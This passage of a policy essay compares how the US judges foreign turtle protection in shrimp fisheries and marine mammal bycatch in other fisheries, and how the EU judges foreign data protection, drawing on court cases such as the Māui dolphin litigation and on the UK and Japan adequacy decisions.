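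Environmental groups went to court to stop the State Department from admitting any shrimp caught with TEDs from uncertified countries. They feared that a government would put TEDs only on the boats that fished for the American market. Rolland Schmitten, the head of the National Marine Fisheries Service, had given the department much the same warning in July 1998. He added that some certified countries might abandon their national programmes or enforce them less.

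The US Court of International Trade repeatedly agreed with the groups, but the government won on appeal, by two judges to one, in the Federal Circuit's *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans* (2002). The majority relied mainly on the text of Section 609, which bans shrimp "which have been harvested with" technology that may harm turtles. It reasoned that how a shrimp was caught does not depend on what other boats in the country were doing. It also noted that Congress had expressly barred products from whole countries in other laws, such as one against large-scale driftnet fishing.

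The majority then considered why Congress had passed the law. The senators who spoke for it were mostly from Gulf states, where shrimpers resented having to use TEDs, and these senators wanted foreign competitors to bear the same cost. The majority concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to protect American shrimpers in the American market, so boats fishing for other markets didn't matter.

Judge Pauline Newman dissented. She read certification of the country as the only way around the ban, and argued that Congress had wanted to protect both turtles and shrimpers. When the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2002, Judge Gajarsa dissented and Newman joined him. He pointed out that a TED releases at most 97 percent of turtles, so even a trawler that uses one is fishing with technology that "may" harm them. He added that a country could undercut American shrimpers by fitting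 TEDs to only part of its fleet. This argument works best if the same companies run boats with and without TEDs, because otherwise the companies that sell to Americans still have to pay for their own TEDs.

On the effect on turtles, the majority answered that a fleet with some TEDs kills fewer turtles than a fleet with none. This is true, but the benefit may be small. Turtles can stay under water for up to 90 minutes, and trawlers usually tow their nets for longer. Suppose that every turtle caught in a net without a TED drowns, that a TED releases 97 percent of turtles, and that a turtle meets several nets in a season. Then:

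chance of surviving = (0.97 × share of boats with TEDs)^(number of nets met)

In an invented example where half the boats have TEDs, a turtle has a 48.5 percent chance of surviving one net and an 11 percent chance of surviving three. With TEDs on every boat, the chance of surviving three nets is 91 percent. For three nets, fitting half the fleet therefore provides an eighth of the benefit of fitting all of it. The environmental groups were right to worry wherever boats with and without TEDs work the same waters.

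The trade court had found little sign of that in 2000. Brazil and Australia were the only uncertified countries selling shrimp to the United States, and boats with and without turtle excluder devices (TEDs) seemed to fish in different places. No country had cut back a national programme to equip only its export boats.

Later lists also show no sign of the feared mass defection. The same twelve countries qualified through comparable programmes in every annual notice from 2023 to 2026, and only Australia and France used the TED route for single fisheries in 2026. The department probably helped prevent defection by insisting on approving each fishery's monitoring in advance. A government can't just sign a form for one shipment, so in practice the department recognises fisheries rather than shipments.

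The State Department can also withdraw approval from part of a country. Malaysia, which had fought the ban at the WTO without applying for certification, later gained access for shrimp caught with TEDs in four of its states. In 2023 the department suspended approval for all four, effective in June, and gave no reason in its public notice.

### How Mexico lost its certification and regained it

The State Department suspended Mexico's certification in spring 2021 because, it said, the country's turtle programme was "no longer comparable" to the American one. Mexico News Daily reported at the time that Mexican shrimpers sent about 80 percent of their exports to the United States and that the industry stood to lose about $300 million a year.

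The evidence came from American inspectors who visited ports on both of Mexico's coasts between 2019 and 2021. They found deficiencies in the use of TEDs on 106 nets, according to Mexico's agriculture ministry. The Mexican government that took office in December 2018 had disbanded a group of officials who trained crews to use the devices. The timing suggests that the loss of this training contributed to the deficiencies, but does not prove it.

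Mexico disputed how much the evidence proved. In the Government of Mexico's *Mexico asks the US to exempt coastal shrimp fishing from the embargo*, a commissioner reported 118 technical deficiencies in 130 TEDs. One device can have several faults, so this count does not show how many of the 130 failed. The commissioner stressed that no turtles had been found in the nets, but that is weak reassurance because inspectors examining equipment in port would hardly expect to see any.

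His other, better objection was that the inspectors had visited only larger trawlers, yet the suspension also covered small coastal boats. When Mexico lost its certification in 2010, it continued to export coastal shrimp with a certificate of origin. SeafoodSource's *Mexican diplomats petition US to end shrimp embargo* (2021) reports that American officials agreed to consider readmitting coastal shrimp if new visits supported it. A finding about a whole country is simpler to enforce than one about a single fleet, but it can shut out fishers whom nobody has inspected.

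To regain certification, the Mexican government promised training, more inspections and documentary evidence of its work by August. It then invited an American delegation for the last two weeks of September, after the new fishing season had opened. According to SeafoodSource's *US lifting import ban on wild caught shrimp from Mexico*, the delegation visited all four ports the ministry had named in advance and three other places.

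On 21 October the State Department certified Mexico again. It reported in *Certification of Mexico* (2021) that its staff and NOAA's had verified a significant improvement in the use of TEDs. Mexico had gone from suspension to certification in less than six months. Much of that time fell in the closed season, so its shrimpers probably lost far less than the annual figure suggests. The process worked quickly because Mexico had shrimp to sell and badly wanted the inspectors to come. A government with nothing to sell would not have had that reason to invite them.

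A country can pass one American test for protecting turtles and fail another. The new certificate covered only the effect of shrimp trawlers on turtles. Under a different law, NOAA Fisheries has also judged that Mexico lacks a comparable programme to protect loggerhead turtles in the North Pacific from accidental capture (*Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch*, 2026).

### How Peru lost its certification

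American shrimpers supplied much of the public evidence on Peru. In August 2024, the Southern Shrimp Alliance and the Port Arthur Area Shrimpers' Association asked the State Department to suspend the certifications of Peru and Guatemala. Three months earlier, the department had confirmed that Peru qualified as a country whose small boats or fishing methods posed no threat to turtles.

The shrimpers cited a published study, written partly by NOAA officials, which concluded that small commercial fisheries in Peru probably caught "tens of thousands" of turtles each year. They also pointed out that Peru's annual reports under the Inter-American turtle convention listed no measures to reduce the harm. Their trade group, the Southern Shrimp Alliance, sets out this case in *State Department Announces Suspension of Peru's Section 609 Certification* (2025). As the group describes it, the study covered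 small-scale fishing in general, so it gives good reason to doubt that small boats are harmless but does not show how many of the turtles were caught by boats fishing for shrimp.

In 2025 the State Department suspended Peru's certification for shrimp exported from 1 June onwards. It gave the same public reason as for Mexico, that the country's programme was no longer comparable. This is odd, because the department had certified Peru on the small-boat finding, not for its programme. If that finding was wrong, the department should have said so. It may have explained the decision better in private correspondence, but other exporters can't tell from the notice whether Peru's fishers had changed their methods or American officials had revised their assessment.

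It is also unclear what Peru would need to do to return to the list. It could adopt a TED programme or show that its shrimp boats don't endanger turtles. Either way, the government can ask for reconsideration and a visit, as Mexico did. Peru was still not on the list in April 2026.

The shrimpers' groups have an interest in keeping foreign shrimp out, though their evidence can still be sound. In 2020 the Southern Shrimp Alliance raised concerns about China, and the department suspended China and Venezuela later that year. But the department kept Guatemala on the list in 2025, even though the groups had complained that Guatemala had no data on turtles caught by its trawlers and seemed not to check TEDs at sea. The department did not publish its reasons for rejecting that complaint.

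### Shrimp that arrives without certification

To enforce Peru's suspension, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) changed its computer system so that importers could no longer combine Peru's country code with box 7(B), as announced in CBP's *Department of State, Office of Marine Conservation (OMC) Valid Country Code Notification* (2025). By the Southern Shrimp Alliance's calculation, the United States still imported 142,800 pounds of wild-caught shrimp from Peru in the first two months of 2026, up from 112,200 pounds in the same months of 2025. The suspension exempted shrimp that had left Peru before June 2025, but that exemption is unlikely to explain imports seven months later.

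The trade group takes its figures from official American import data, which have separated wild-caught from farmed shrimp only since July 2021, when the government adopted new tariff codes at the group's request. Its figures for two countries that have never had certification show a sharp fall:

| Imports recorded as wild-caught | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 6.7 million pounds ($26.4 million) | 107,000 pounds ($390,000) |
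| Indonesia | About 1 million pounds ($4.3 million) | 258,000 pounds ($734,000) |

The Southern Shrimp Alliance attributes the fall to better enforcement. NOAA Fisheries has published details of wild-caught shrimp from China and Vietnam that officials turned away, so some enforcement certainly took place. But the import data show only how importers classified the shrimp, not how it was caught. Some Indian shrimp recorded as wild in 2022 may have been farmed, and some importers may since have learned to describe wild shrimp as farmed. Either would make enforcement look more successful than it was.

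The trade group also has a reason to say that enforcement works but remains incomplete, since that makes the strongest case for funding it. The group lobbied for an appropriation of up to $600,000 for Section 609 work in the 2026 fiscal year. By its figures, the remaining gap in enforcement is small. In 2025, the United States imported a little over $3.9 million of wild-caught shrimp from Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, about 1.2 percent of its total wild-caught shrimp imports.

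India's behaviour is better evidence that the ban has some effect. An Indian government report quoted by the group says officials held 152 TED awareness programmes, 72 special campaigns and 14 trials on boats, and explicitly links this work to American import rules. India has also added TEDs to a subsidy scheme, with the central government paying 60 percent of the shared public cost and the states 40 percent. These steps still fall far short of requiring TEDs across India's large fleet and enforcing the rule.

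None of these figures measures how many turtles survive. Judge Newman's dissent in the Federal Circuit case cites a 1987 estimate that 11,179 turtles died each year off the south-eastern United States, and another that shrimp trawlers killed 124,000 a year worldwide. Both date from before the ban applied worldwide, so they show how serious the problem was but not how much the ban has reduced it. The department's annual notices contain no count of turtles caught by foreign fleets, and a TED that passes inspection is only indirect evidence that fewer turtles are drowning.

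## How marine mammal rules compare measured results

The State Department deems a country's turtle catch rate comparable once the country requires turtle excluder devices (TEDs), so it doesn't count drowned turtles. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 seems to require a count of the mammals harmed. It requires the US government to ban imports of fish caught with technology that kills or seriously injures ocean mammals "in excess of United States standards", and to "insist on reasonable proof" of those effects from each exporting government.

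For more than fifty years the government did not fully apply this ban. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick*, Judge Gary Katzmann (2026) recounts how environmental groups sued in the US Court of International Trade to have it enforced. One lawsuit led NOAA Fisheries to issue detailed import rules in 2016, which exempted all exporters for five years. The agency then extended the exemption three times, to the end of 2025. Three groups sued again in August 2024, and the agency settled in January 2025, agreeing to judge every fishery by September 2025 and to start banning imports on 1 January 2026.

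### How the 2016 rule works

Under the 2016 rule, officials judge each foreign fishery separately, so a government can get approval for one kind of net but not another. They first sort the fisheries by risk. About 1,100 are "exempt", meaning they have at most a remote chance of catching a marine mammal. The other 1,400 or so are called "export" fisheries, although both groups may export fish to the United States.

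For either group, a government must show that it bans fishers from deliberately killing marine mammals, or that it can reliably certify that its exports involved no such killing. For an export fishery, it must also show that its programme for limiting accidental deaths is comparable in effectiveness to the American one.

*Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (2025) explains how the agency made the comparison. It is a memo by Alexa Cole, who runs the agency's international office, recommending the 2025 decisions. Foreign governments entered their data in an online system, including yearly marine mammal deaths and injuries for each fishery. The system averaged the deaths over the years, added up all the fisheries that catch animals from the same population, and checked the total against a limit. Adding them together matters because several fisheries can each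 kill a few animals and together kill too many.

### A limit of one dolphin in nine years

The limit is called potential biological removal (PBR). It is the largest number of animals that a population can lose each year, on top of natural deaths, and still reach or keep a healthy size:

PBR = minimum population × half the maximum yearly growth rate × recovery factor

The recovery factor ranges from 0.1 to 1, and a lower factor leaves more of the population's growth for rebuilding. The minimum population must be a number that scientists are reasonably sure the true population equals or exceeds. A poor survey therefore lowers the limit, which gives governments a reason to count properly.

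New Zealand's Māui dolphin is an example of how the formula applies to a very small population. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2025), in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, sets out the agency's inputs. The agency uses a default growth rate of 0.04 for whales and dolphins and a recovery factor of 0.1 for endangered species. It puts the population at 54, while scientists at the International Whaling Commission put it at 48. American law also sets a goal of bringing deaths close to zero, which regulations define as a tenth of PBR.

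| | If there are 54 dolphins | If there are 48 dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| PBR | 54 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.108 deaths a year, or one in about 9 years | 48 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.096 deaths a year, or one in about 10 years |
| A tenth of PBR | One death in about 93 years | One death in about 104 years |

With the same defaults, any endangered population of fewer than 500 whales or dolphins has a limit below one death a year.

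New Zealand estimates that fishing kills 0.056 Māui dolphins a year, or about one every 18 years, and NOAA Fisheries accepted that estimate in 2026. This rate is roughly half the limit but five or six times the near-zero goal. The size of the population is disputed, but both results hold whether there are 48 dolphins or 54. The accuracy of the death estimate matters much more.

### Why a few observed trips cannot confirm it

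Observers on boats will almost never see an event that happens once in nine years. If deaths occur independently and observers notice every death on the trips they watch, then:

chance of seeing no deaths = e^(−deaths per year × share of fishing observed × years)

Suppose that a fleet kills 1.08 Māui dolphins a year, ten times the limit, and that observers watch a tenth of its fishing. The observers would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no deaths in one year and a 58 percent chance of seeing none in five years, so five years without an observed death is very weak evidence that a fleet is within the limit.

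If observers watched every trip, officials would need about 28 years without an observed death to be 95 percent confident that deaths were below the limit. They would need about 280 years if observers watched only a tenth of the trips.

New Zealand told the American court that the last confirmed dolphin death from commercial fishing was in 2012. Even if observers had watched every net since then, a fleet whose average kill rate was exactly at the limit would have had about a one in five chance of reaching 2026 without killing a dolphin.

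Carcass evidence is also inconclusive. The environmental group suing over the dolphins cited one that had washed ashore, but it had decomposed too far for the pathologist to determine the cause of death. The cuts in its skin did not look typical of a net and might have come from shellfish beds. Population surveys show that the dolphins declined by 3 to 4 percent a year between 2001 and 2021. In a population of 54, that would be about two animals a year, nearly twenty times the limit, but the cause of death can't be determined from a survey.

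New Zealand therefore estimates deaths with a computer model, the Spatially Explicit Fisheries Risk Assessment. Māui dolphin deaths would exceed the limit if the true number were about twice the model's estimate. The estimate uses data reported in 2021, and reviewers at the International Whaling Commission have criticised the model. The model may still be the best method available, but nobody could confirm its estimate to within a factor of two by watching boats for a few years.

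A state judging a rival's AI halt would have a similar problem. Finding no secret training runs is good evidence that there were none only if the state would probably have noticed one.

### What NOAA Fisheries decided in 2025

NOAA Fisheries, or NMFS in its legal notices, announced its decisions on 2 September 2025. It had assessed about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations and refused 240 fisheries in 46 of them. NMFS's *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025) lists the results by nation:

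| Result | Nations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every fishery | 89 | Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, Norway |
| Refusal for some fisheries | 34 | China, Ecuador, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam |
| Refusal for every fishery | 8 | Namibia, Russia, Togo |
| Refusal because the government did not apply | 4 | Benin, Haiti, Iran, Venezuela |

The eight nations that applied and had all their fisheries refused sold only $12.8 million of seafood to the United States in 2024, about 0.05 percent of US edible seafood imports. The partial refusals matter more. Cole estimates that trade worth about $3.6 billion falls under customs codes linked to the refused fisheries, though the bans cover only some of it. Fish that shares a code with banned fish needs a certificate showing it did not come from a refused fishery.

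Of the nations that failed completely, most allowed fishers to kill marine mammals deliberately in at least some fisheries. Many partial refusals were for fisheries that used dangerous gear or put vulnerable species at risk without enough monitoring or protection. Officials paid particular attention to gillnets, walls of mesh that entangle animals that swim into them. So although the test concerns results, officials seem to have decided many cases by looking at laws, gear and monitoring, much as the State Department does for shrimp.

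They also relied heavily on what foreign governments told them. They deferred to each government's interpretation of its own laws, and they generally considered evidence from outsiders only during a public comment period. The shrimp programme is more open to evidence from private groups, which allowed American shrimpers to challenge Peru's certification.

Approvals run until the end of 2029, but a government can reapply for a refused fishery at any time. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*, Grenada and New Caledonia went from complete refusal to complete approval in about six months. Ireland and Suriname have also gained approval for all their fisheries.

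### When the data are missing

Many governments had never counted their marine mammals or the number that fishing killed. NOAA Fisheries had no single rule for such gaps:

| What was missing | What the agency did | Effect on the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Enough facts to judge a fishery's risk | Classed it as an export fishery | Stricter test |
| A population survey | Let the government use published figures from a "Lookup Table" | Could apply without doing a survey |
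| A limit on accidental deaths | Calculated PBR if it had a population figure, and otherwise let the government enter "unknown" | Could apply without a limit |
| Good evidence about a programme | Drew "reasonable conclusions" from other information, which could include similar fisheries | Depended on officials' judgement |
| The whole application | Refused every fishery | Ban |
| The agency's own decision, before 2026 | Generally let imports continue | No ban |

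The last default probably had the largest effect. For more than nine years after the 2016 rule, exporters could usually sell whether they had excellent data or none. From January 2026, a nation without a finding could not sell, even if its fishing had not changed.

Letting governments enter "unknown" also weakens the PBR formula's incentive to conduct good surveys. A government with a poor survey gets a low limit that its boats might exceed, while one with no survey may have no limit at all. Officials can correct for this by treating missing data as a risk, as they did when they classified fisheries. It is harder to tell whether they did so consistently in the final decisions.

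The Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American trade group, complains in *Marine Mammal Protection Act: NOAA Fisheries Lets Foreign Fishermen Off Easy* that the agency approved Peru's commercial shrimp fishery while noting that the fishery had no observer programme. The complaint is fair if nobody had other good evidence of what Peru's nets caught.

NOAA Fisheries can reply that American fisheries have similar gaps. Cole acknowledges that some have no observer requirements and that officials sometimes lack the data to calculate PBR. When deaths exceed PBR, the law doesn't require the agency to close the fishery, and the agency usually reconvenes a team to work out further measures. It has six plans for such measures, covering 32 populations, among hundreds of American fisheries. Many foreign programmes with poor data are comparable if "United States standards" means what American regulators achieve,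 but many American fisheries might fail too if the phrase means the goals in the statute.

### The vaquita embargo

Mexico faced an import ban despite the exemption period. The vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, lives in the northern Gulf of California, and gillnets have helped bring it close to extinction. Environmental groups sued in March 2018, and that July the trade court ordered a ban on fish from four Mexican gillnet fisheries in the vaquita's range. The court read "United States standards" to include the statute's near-zero goal.

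In March 2020 NOAA Fisheries found that Mexico lacked a comparable programme and imposed a ban that covered more kinds of fish than the court's order. The court then lifted its order. The agency kept its ban in place in 2025. Mexico must show that it has both adopted and enforced rules that make fishing safe for vaquitas, so uncertainty about enforcement now counts against Mexico.

### The Māui dolphin cases

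The conservation group Sea Shepherd petitioned for a similar ban on fish from New Zealand in 2019. NOAA Fisheries refused, and the group sued. In *Sea Shepherd New Zealand v. United States* (2022), the trade court temporarily banned several kinds of fish caught with trawls and set nets (anchored gillnets) off the west coast of the North Island. New Zealand then sent more information, the agency issued a favourable finding in January 2024, and the court lifted the ban. Judge Katzmann called the outcome "far from a bill of health" for the Maui dolphin, according to SeafoodSource's *Maui dolphin case is dismissed, eliminating prohibition of US imports*.

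Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders, a New Zealand charity with one part-time employee, challenged the 2024 finding and won in August 2025. Choe-Groves found that the agency had approved New Zealand in a "cursory seven-page document" with hardly any evidence. The document gave the population as 43, which the agency later said was a typing error for 54. It omitted the estimate of 48. It listed a limit of one dolphin without specifying a period, though one death a year would be about nine times PBR. It also put monitoring at 90 percent of fishing in the dolphins' habitat, while New Zealand's own charts suggested 50 to 70 percent, and as little as 2 percent in some places.

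New Zealand's government answered "no" when its application asked whether it had an overarching regulation aimed at reducing accidental deaths to near zero. The agency found the programme comparable anyway, without explaining why.

The judge annulled the finding but did not order a ban. Radio New Zealand's *Small NZ charity takes big swing at US government* (2026) reports that the agency approved New Zealand's fisheries again within days, as part of its worldwide decisions. The charity sued again, and in March 2026 NOAA Fisheries issued another favourable finding, with a 67-page explanation.

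On 13 July 2026 Judge Choe-Groves let the charity's latest case proceed but refused to ban imports in the meantime (Choe-Groves 2026). The agency had now explained that it used the figure of 54 rather than 48 because it considered the whaling commission's data behind the lower figure good enough only for a general indication. It had also explained why it considered New Zealand's targets comparable to the near-zero goal, although the United States aims to reach its goal within five years and New Zealand allows up to 20. The judge found these explanations plausible enough at a preliminary stage, but she has not yet decided whether the agency's comparability finding is lawful.

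Conditions at sea had changed very little between the judge's two rulings. By the charity's account, New Zealand had not amended its rules on Māui dolphins since 2020. The court was reviewing whether officials had considered the evidence and given reasons, so a better memo could succeed after an earlier one had failed, even without a change in the rules. This kind of review catches careless findings, but it doesn't measure how many dolphins die.

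### The crab case and the remaining challenges

In October 2025 American seafood importers sued over that year's findings against swimming crab fisheries in Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They argued that officials should have looked at conservation results instead of looking for American-style regulation, according to WBOC's *Eastern Shore seafood companies say potential crab import bans could threaten jobs*. One company, Phillips Foods, said that nearly $180 million of its annual revenue depended on these fisheries.

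The government settled by agreeing to postpone the ban and reconsider its refusals. The environmental groups objected that this broke their earlier settlement with the government, because the regulations keep a ban in force while officials reconsider a refusal. In May 2026 NOAA Fisheries approved the crab fisheries of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam after receiving more information, but again refused those of the Philippines. Katzmann dismissed the environmental groups' motion as moot that August, so he did not rule on whether the delay was allowed.

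Another challenge is pending. In May 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the three groups behind the 2024 lawsuit, contested approvals for fisheries in Argentina, Ecuador, India, Norway, Taiwan, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Vanuatu.

### Whether to refuse or admit without data

The case for refusing imports when data is missing starts with the statute, which tells officials to insist on proof from the exporting government. That government controls the boats and can put observers or cameras on them. If its exporters can keep selling without data, it has little reason to collect any, especially since the data might hurt its case. Wrongly allowing imports is also the worse error, because it could contribute to a dolphin species' extinction, while exporters who are wrongly refused can regain the market later.

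The case for admitting imports when data are missing is that missing data are not evidence of harm. Poor countries often can't afford to survey whales and dolphins, so refusing their fish may punish them for being poor. A ban also hurts importers and workers who have no control over foreign fishing, and it may not save any animals. New Zealand's director of fisheries management told the court that her government changed none of its fishing measures on the west coast during the 17-month temporary ban. The United States takes only about 8 percent of New Zealand's wild-caught finfish exports, and American government lawyers argued that no ban under this law had ever closed a foreign fishery.

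Choe-Groves replied that Congress had chosen import bans as an effective remedy. That addresses whether the charity can sue, but not whether bans work in practice. The charity argued more convincingly that New Zealand had no reason to change its rules while it expected another favourable finding to end the ban, though nobody can test that explanation until a ban stays in place.

The ban and the threat of one brought in more information from New Zealand and from the crab fisheries. This is a good reason to refuse by default when a government could reasonably collect the data, with time and help for those that can't yet do so. Refusing by default doesn't help much with the Māui dolphin, because even a rich and willing government can't measure a rate of one death in nine years. For such a small population, officials would do better to check whether any dangerous nets remain where the animals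 live, which they can do far sooner than they can count deaths.

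## How the EU assesses whether foreign data protection is adequate

The European Commission, the EU's executive, judges whether another country's legal system is good enough at preventing and punishing the misuse of personal data. It does so under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission doesn't try to count privacy violations abroad the way NOAA Fisheries tries to count dead dolphins. Most people never learn that a company or a spy agency has misused their data, so any count would miss most cases.

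### What an adequacy decision unlocks

Under an adequacy decision, a company in Paris can send customer records to a company in Seoul almost as freely as to one in Berlin. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes such transfers as "assimilated to intra-EU transmissions of data". The French company still has to follow the rest of the GDPR, for example by keeping the records secure.

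Without an adequacy decision, exporters usually rely on standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules. *European Commission Indicates That The UK Remains Adequate* (Castro-Edwards, 2025) describes both tools. The Commission writes the standard clauses, and the foreign recipient signs them. Binding corporate rules are a multinational's internal privacy code, which European regulators must approve.

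A contract with the recipient doesn't bind the recipient's government, which may still demand the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, therefore expects exporters to study the destination country's law. If the law falls short, they must find extra safeguards case by case, such as encryption, and the EDPB (2021) published recommendations to help them. Each exporter in effect makes a small comparability finding, though an exporter such as a payroll firm knows far less about foreign surveillance law than the Commission does.

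Refusal therefore has milder consequences than it does for shrimp. A country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but its companies and their European customers have to spend more on lawyers.

### Article 45 step by step

Article 45 belongs to the GDPR's chapter on *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*. It tells the Commission to consider three groups of matters:

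- **Law and practice.** These include respect for human rights, privacy legislation, the state's access to data for policing and national security, court decisions, and rights that people can enforce. The Commission must also look at how the country implements its laws and what happens when data move on to another country.
- **Supervision.** The country needs at least one independent regulator that works effectively and has adequate powers of enforcement.
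- **International commitments.** Treaties count, especially those on personal data.

The article doesn't specify how much weight each matter carries or how well a country must do on any of them. It also lets the Commission recognise a territory, a sector or an international organisation, so a weakness in one part of a legal system need not exclude the whole country.

The Commission first publishes a draft decision and asks the EDPB for an opinion, which it doesn't have to follow. Representatives of the member states then vote, and a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their populations, can block the draft. If the representatives approve, the Commission adopts the decision. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision that exceeds the Commission's powers, but they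 can't force it to.

After adopting a decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If it learns that protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and in urgent cases it can do so immediately. It must then consult the country about fixing the problem. Withdrawal isn't retroactive, and exporters can go back to using contracts.

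The Commission must withdraw its approval if the evidence shows that a country's data protection is no longer adequate, but the Commission itself decides whether the evidence shows this. To withdraw approval, it would also have to admit that a country it had approved no longer deserved it.

### The checklist

The Commission and the Board use a checklist called the *Adequacy Referential* (2017), written by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. It separates the content of foreign rules from how the country enforces them, and adds four guarantees on state access to data.

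| Part | What the foreign system must provide |
|---|---|
| Content, for all data | Basic concepts consistent with the EU's; lawful and fair grounds for using data; use only for compatible purposes; accurate data, and no more than necessary; limits on storage; security; openness towards the people concerned; rights to see, correct, erase and object; protection that continues if data go to another country |
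| Content, for some uses | Extra safeguards for sensitive data; a free right to refuse direct marketing; limits on important decisions made entirely by machine |
| Enforcement | An independent regulator that can start its own investigations; a good level of compliance; organisations that can demonstrate their compliance; help for individuals and effective remedies, including compensation |
| State access | Clear and accessible legal rules; access that is necessary and proportionate; independent oversight; effective remedies |

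According to the Working Party, a country's law must contain specific and enforceable provisions, but it need not copy European law "point by point". A general constitutional right to privacy would not be enough.

An assessor can check most of the content by reading statutes. Enforcement is harder to check because the assessor needs to know what regulators and companies do. The Working Party recognised that rules protect people only if organisations follow them, and told the Commission to verify regularly that the rules worked. But it proposed hardly any measurements. It asked assessors to consider the regulator's staff and budget without suggesting how large either should be. A "good level of compliance" could mean that 60 percent of companies obey the law or that 95 percent do.

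### Evidence from documents and assurances

The evidence consists mainly of legal texts, court judgments, regulators' reports, correspondence and meetings with foreign officials. The Commission says its monitoring of the United Kingdom drew on British case law and the work of the British privacy regulator and other oversight bodies. It also sends review missions to some countries, and the Working Party asked to join these missions.

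The Board reexamines the Commission's evidence but seldom gathers much of its own. The EDPB's *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), on the United Kingdom, relied on the draft and on documents the Commission supplied. If the Commission had overlooked a British practice that those documents did not mention, the Board could easily have missed it too.

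Someone could test practice more directly by asking a random sample of 200 foreign companies for the personal data they hold on a volunteer, then counting how many reply lawfully and on time. Neither Article 45 nor the checklist requires such a test. Companies in the EU would have to be tested too, as a baseline, because they also break privacy law. The certifying state would have to decide whether foreigners must match its rules or its results, a question that also arose over Australian salmon and American fisheries.

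Such a test would in any case reveal little about intelligence agencies, which don't tell people that their messages have been read. The Commission has to judge these agencies from published law, oversight reports and assurances from their governments. The annexes to its decisions on Japan and South Korea include such assurances. A government that secretly exceeded its legal powers could supply the same documents as one that obeyed the law.

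In this respect an adequacy assessment is like judging a rival's AI halt from outside. But the Commission mostly assesses friendly democracies, where courts, journalists and oversight bodies may expose what an agency has hidden. A certifying state could not count on this help when judging a closed or hostile rival.

### Japan and its extra rules for European data

In January 2019, Japan received the first adequacy decision under the GDPR. Its privacy law was narrower than the EU's in several places, so its privacy regulator issued binding Supplementary Rules that applied only to data arriving from Europe. Japan did not change the law for everyone at first.

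These rules required Japanese companies to treat information about sex life, sexual orientation and trade-union membership as sensitive. They also gave people rights over data that a company planned to delete within six months, which Japanese law excluded at the time. Finally, they tightened the conditions for sending European data on to a third country. The decision covers only transfers to private-sector organisations, as The Open University's *Areas with Adequacy Decisions* notes.

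The arrangement resembles fitting turtle excluder devices only to boats that fish for the American market. That may do little for turtles, but special rules for exports make more sense for data, because a company can protect one person's record without protecting others. However, the company must always know which records came from Europe, even after copying them or merging them with others.

The Board raised this difficulty in its December 2018 opinion on the draft. It also doubted that Europeans who didn't speak Japanese could easily use Japanese complaint services, and asked the Commission to monitor the new system closely.

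The Commission had planned a first review after two years, but it didn't publish its report until April 2023, more than four years after adopting the decision. By then Japan had extended its general law to data kept for less than six months, which it had previously protected only if the data was transferred from the EU. This doesn't prove that the adequacy decision caused the change.

### The United Kingdom's expiry date

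The United Kingdom had only recently left the EU, so its privacy law was still almost the same as the EU's, but there was a risk that it would change later. When the Commission recognised the country's data protection as adequate in June 2021, it therefore set the decision to expire after four years, the first time an adequacy decision had an expiry date.

The Commission also excluded data transferred for immigration control, because British law let officials withhold some privacy rights in that field. This let the Commission recognise the rest of the system while it waited for the law to improve.

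| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2021 | The Commission adopts the decision, to expire on 27 June 2025 |
| 23 October 2024 | The British government introduces the Data (Use and Access) Bill |
| 24 June 2025 | The Commission extends the decision to 27 December 2025 because the law is still changing |
| 22 July 2025 | The Commission starts the renewal procedure with a new draft |
| 16 October 2025 | The EDPB adopts its opinion |
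| 19 December 2025 | The Commission renews the decision, now including immigration data |
| 27 December 2031 | The renewed decision expires unless the Commission renews it again |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) is one such assessment. It considers, among other changes, a new legal basis for using personal data, called a "recognised legitimate interest". Companies normally have to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use, but the new basis removes this requirement for certain purposes, such as preventing crime or responding to an emergency.

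The Commission accepted the change because British law restricts it. Parliament has listed the permitted purposes, none of them commercial, and public authorities can't use this legal basis for their own tasks. A minister can add purposes only if they serve specified public interests, and must first consult the regulator. These are real limits, but the Commission identified them by reading the new law, before companies had much chance to use it. The Commission also had to assess the regulator's new governing structure before it was in place.

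The Board welcomed the "continuing alignment" of British and European law but had many reservations. It asked for a closer look at a 2023 act that stopped EU legal principles from applying directly in Britain and ended the primacy of retained EU law over domestic law. The Board called this "a significant change in the UK legal order", while the Commission described the amendments to data protection law as "limited".

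The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a large constitutional change need not alter the privacy rules much at first. The Commission could point out that British courts must still interpret unmodified rules in line with older EU case law. New British legislation is also presumed to respect data protection law unless Parliament expressly decides otherwise. The Board was more concerned about the future, and wanted the Commission to watch areas where ministers could now change the rules with less parliamentary scrutiny.

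The United Kingdom also decides which countries may receive data from Britain, so the EU has to assess how it makes those decisions. The European Data Protection Board noted that the new British test leaves out several elements that the old one listed, including the foreign country's security law, effective rights and an independent regulator. If Britain approved a country that the EU would reject, European data could reach that country through Britain.

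The Board also had reservations about police exemptions on national security grounds and intelligence agencies' use of large datasets. It objected to British powers to make companies remove encryption, and reminded the Commission that Article 45 covers how a country implements its laws as well as their content.

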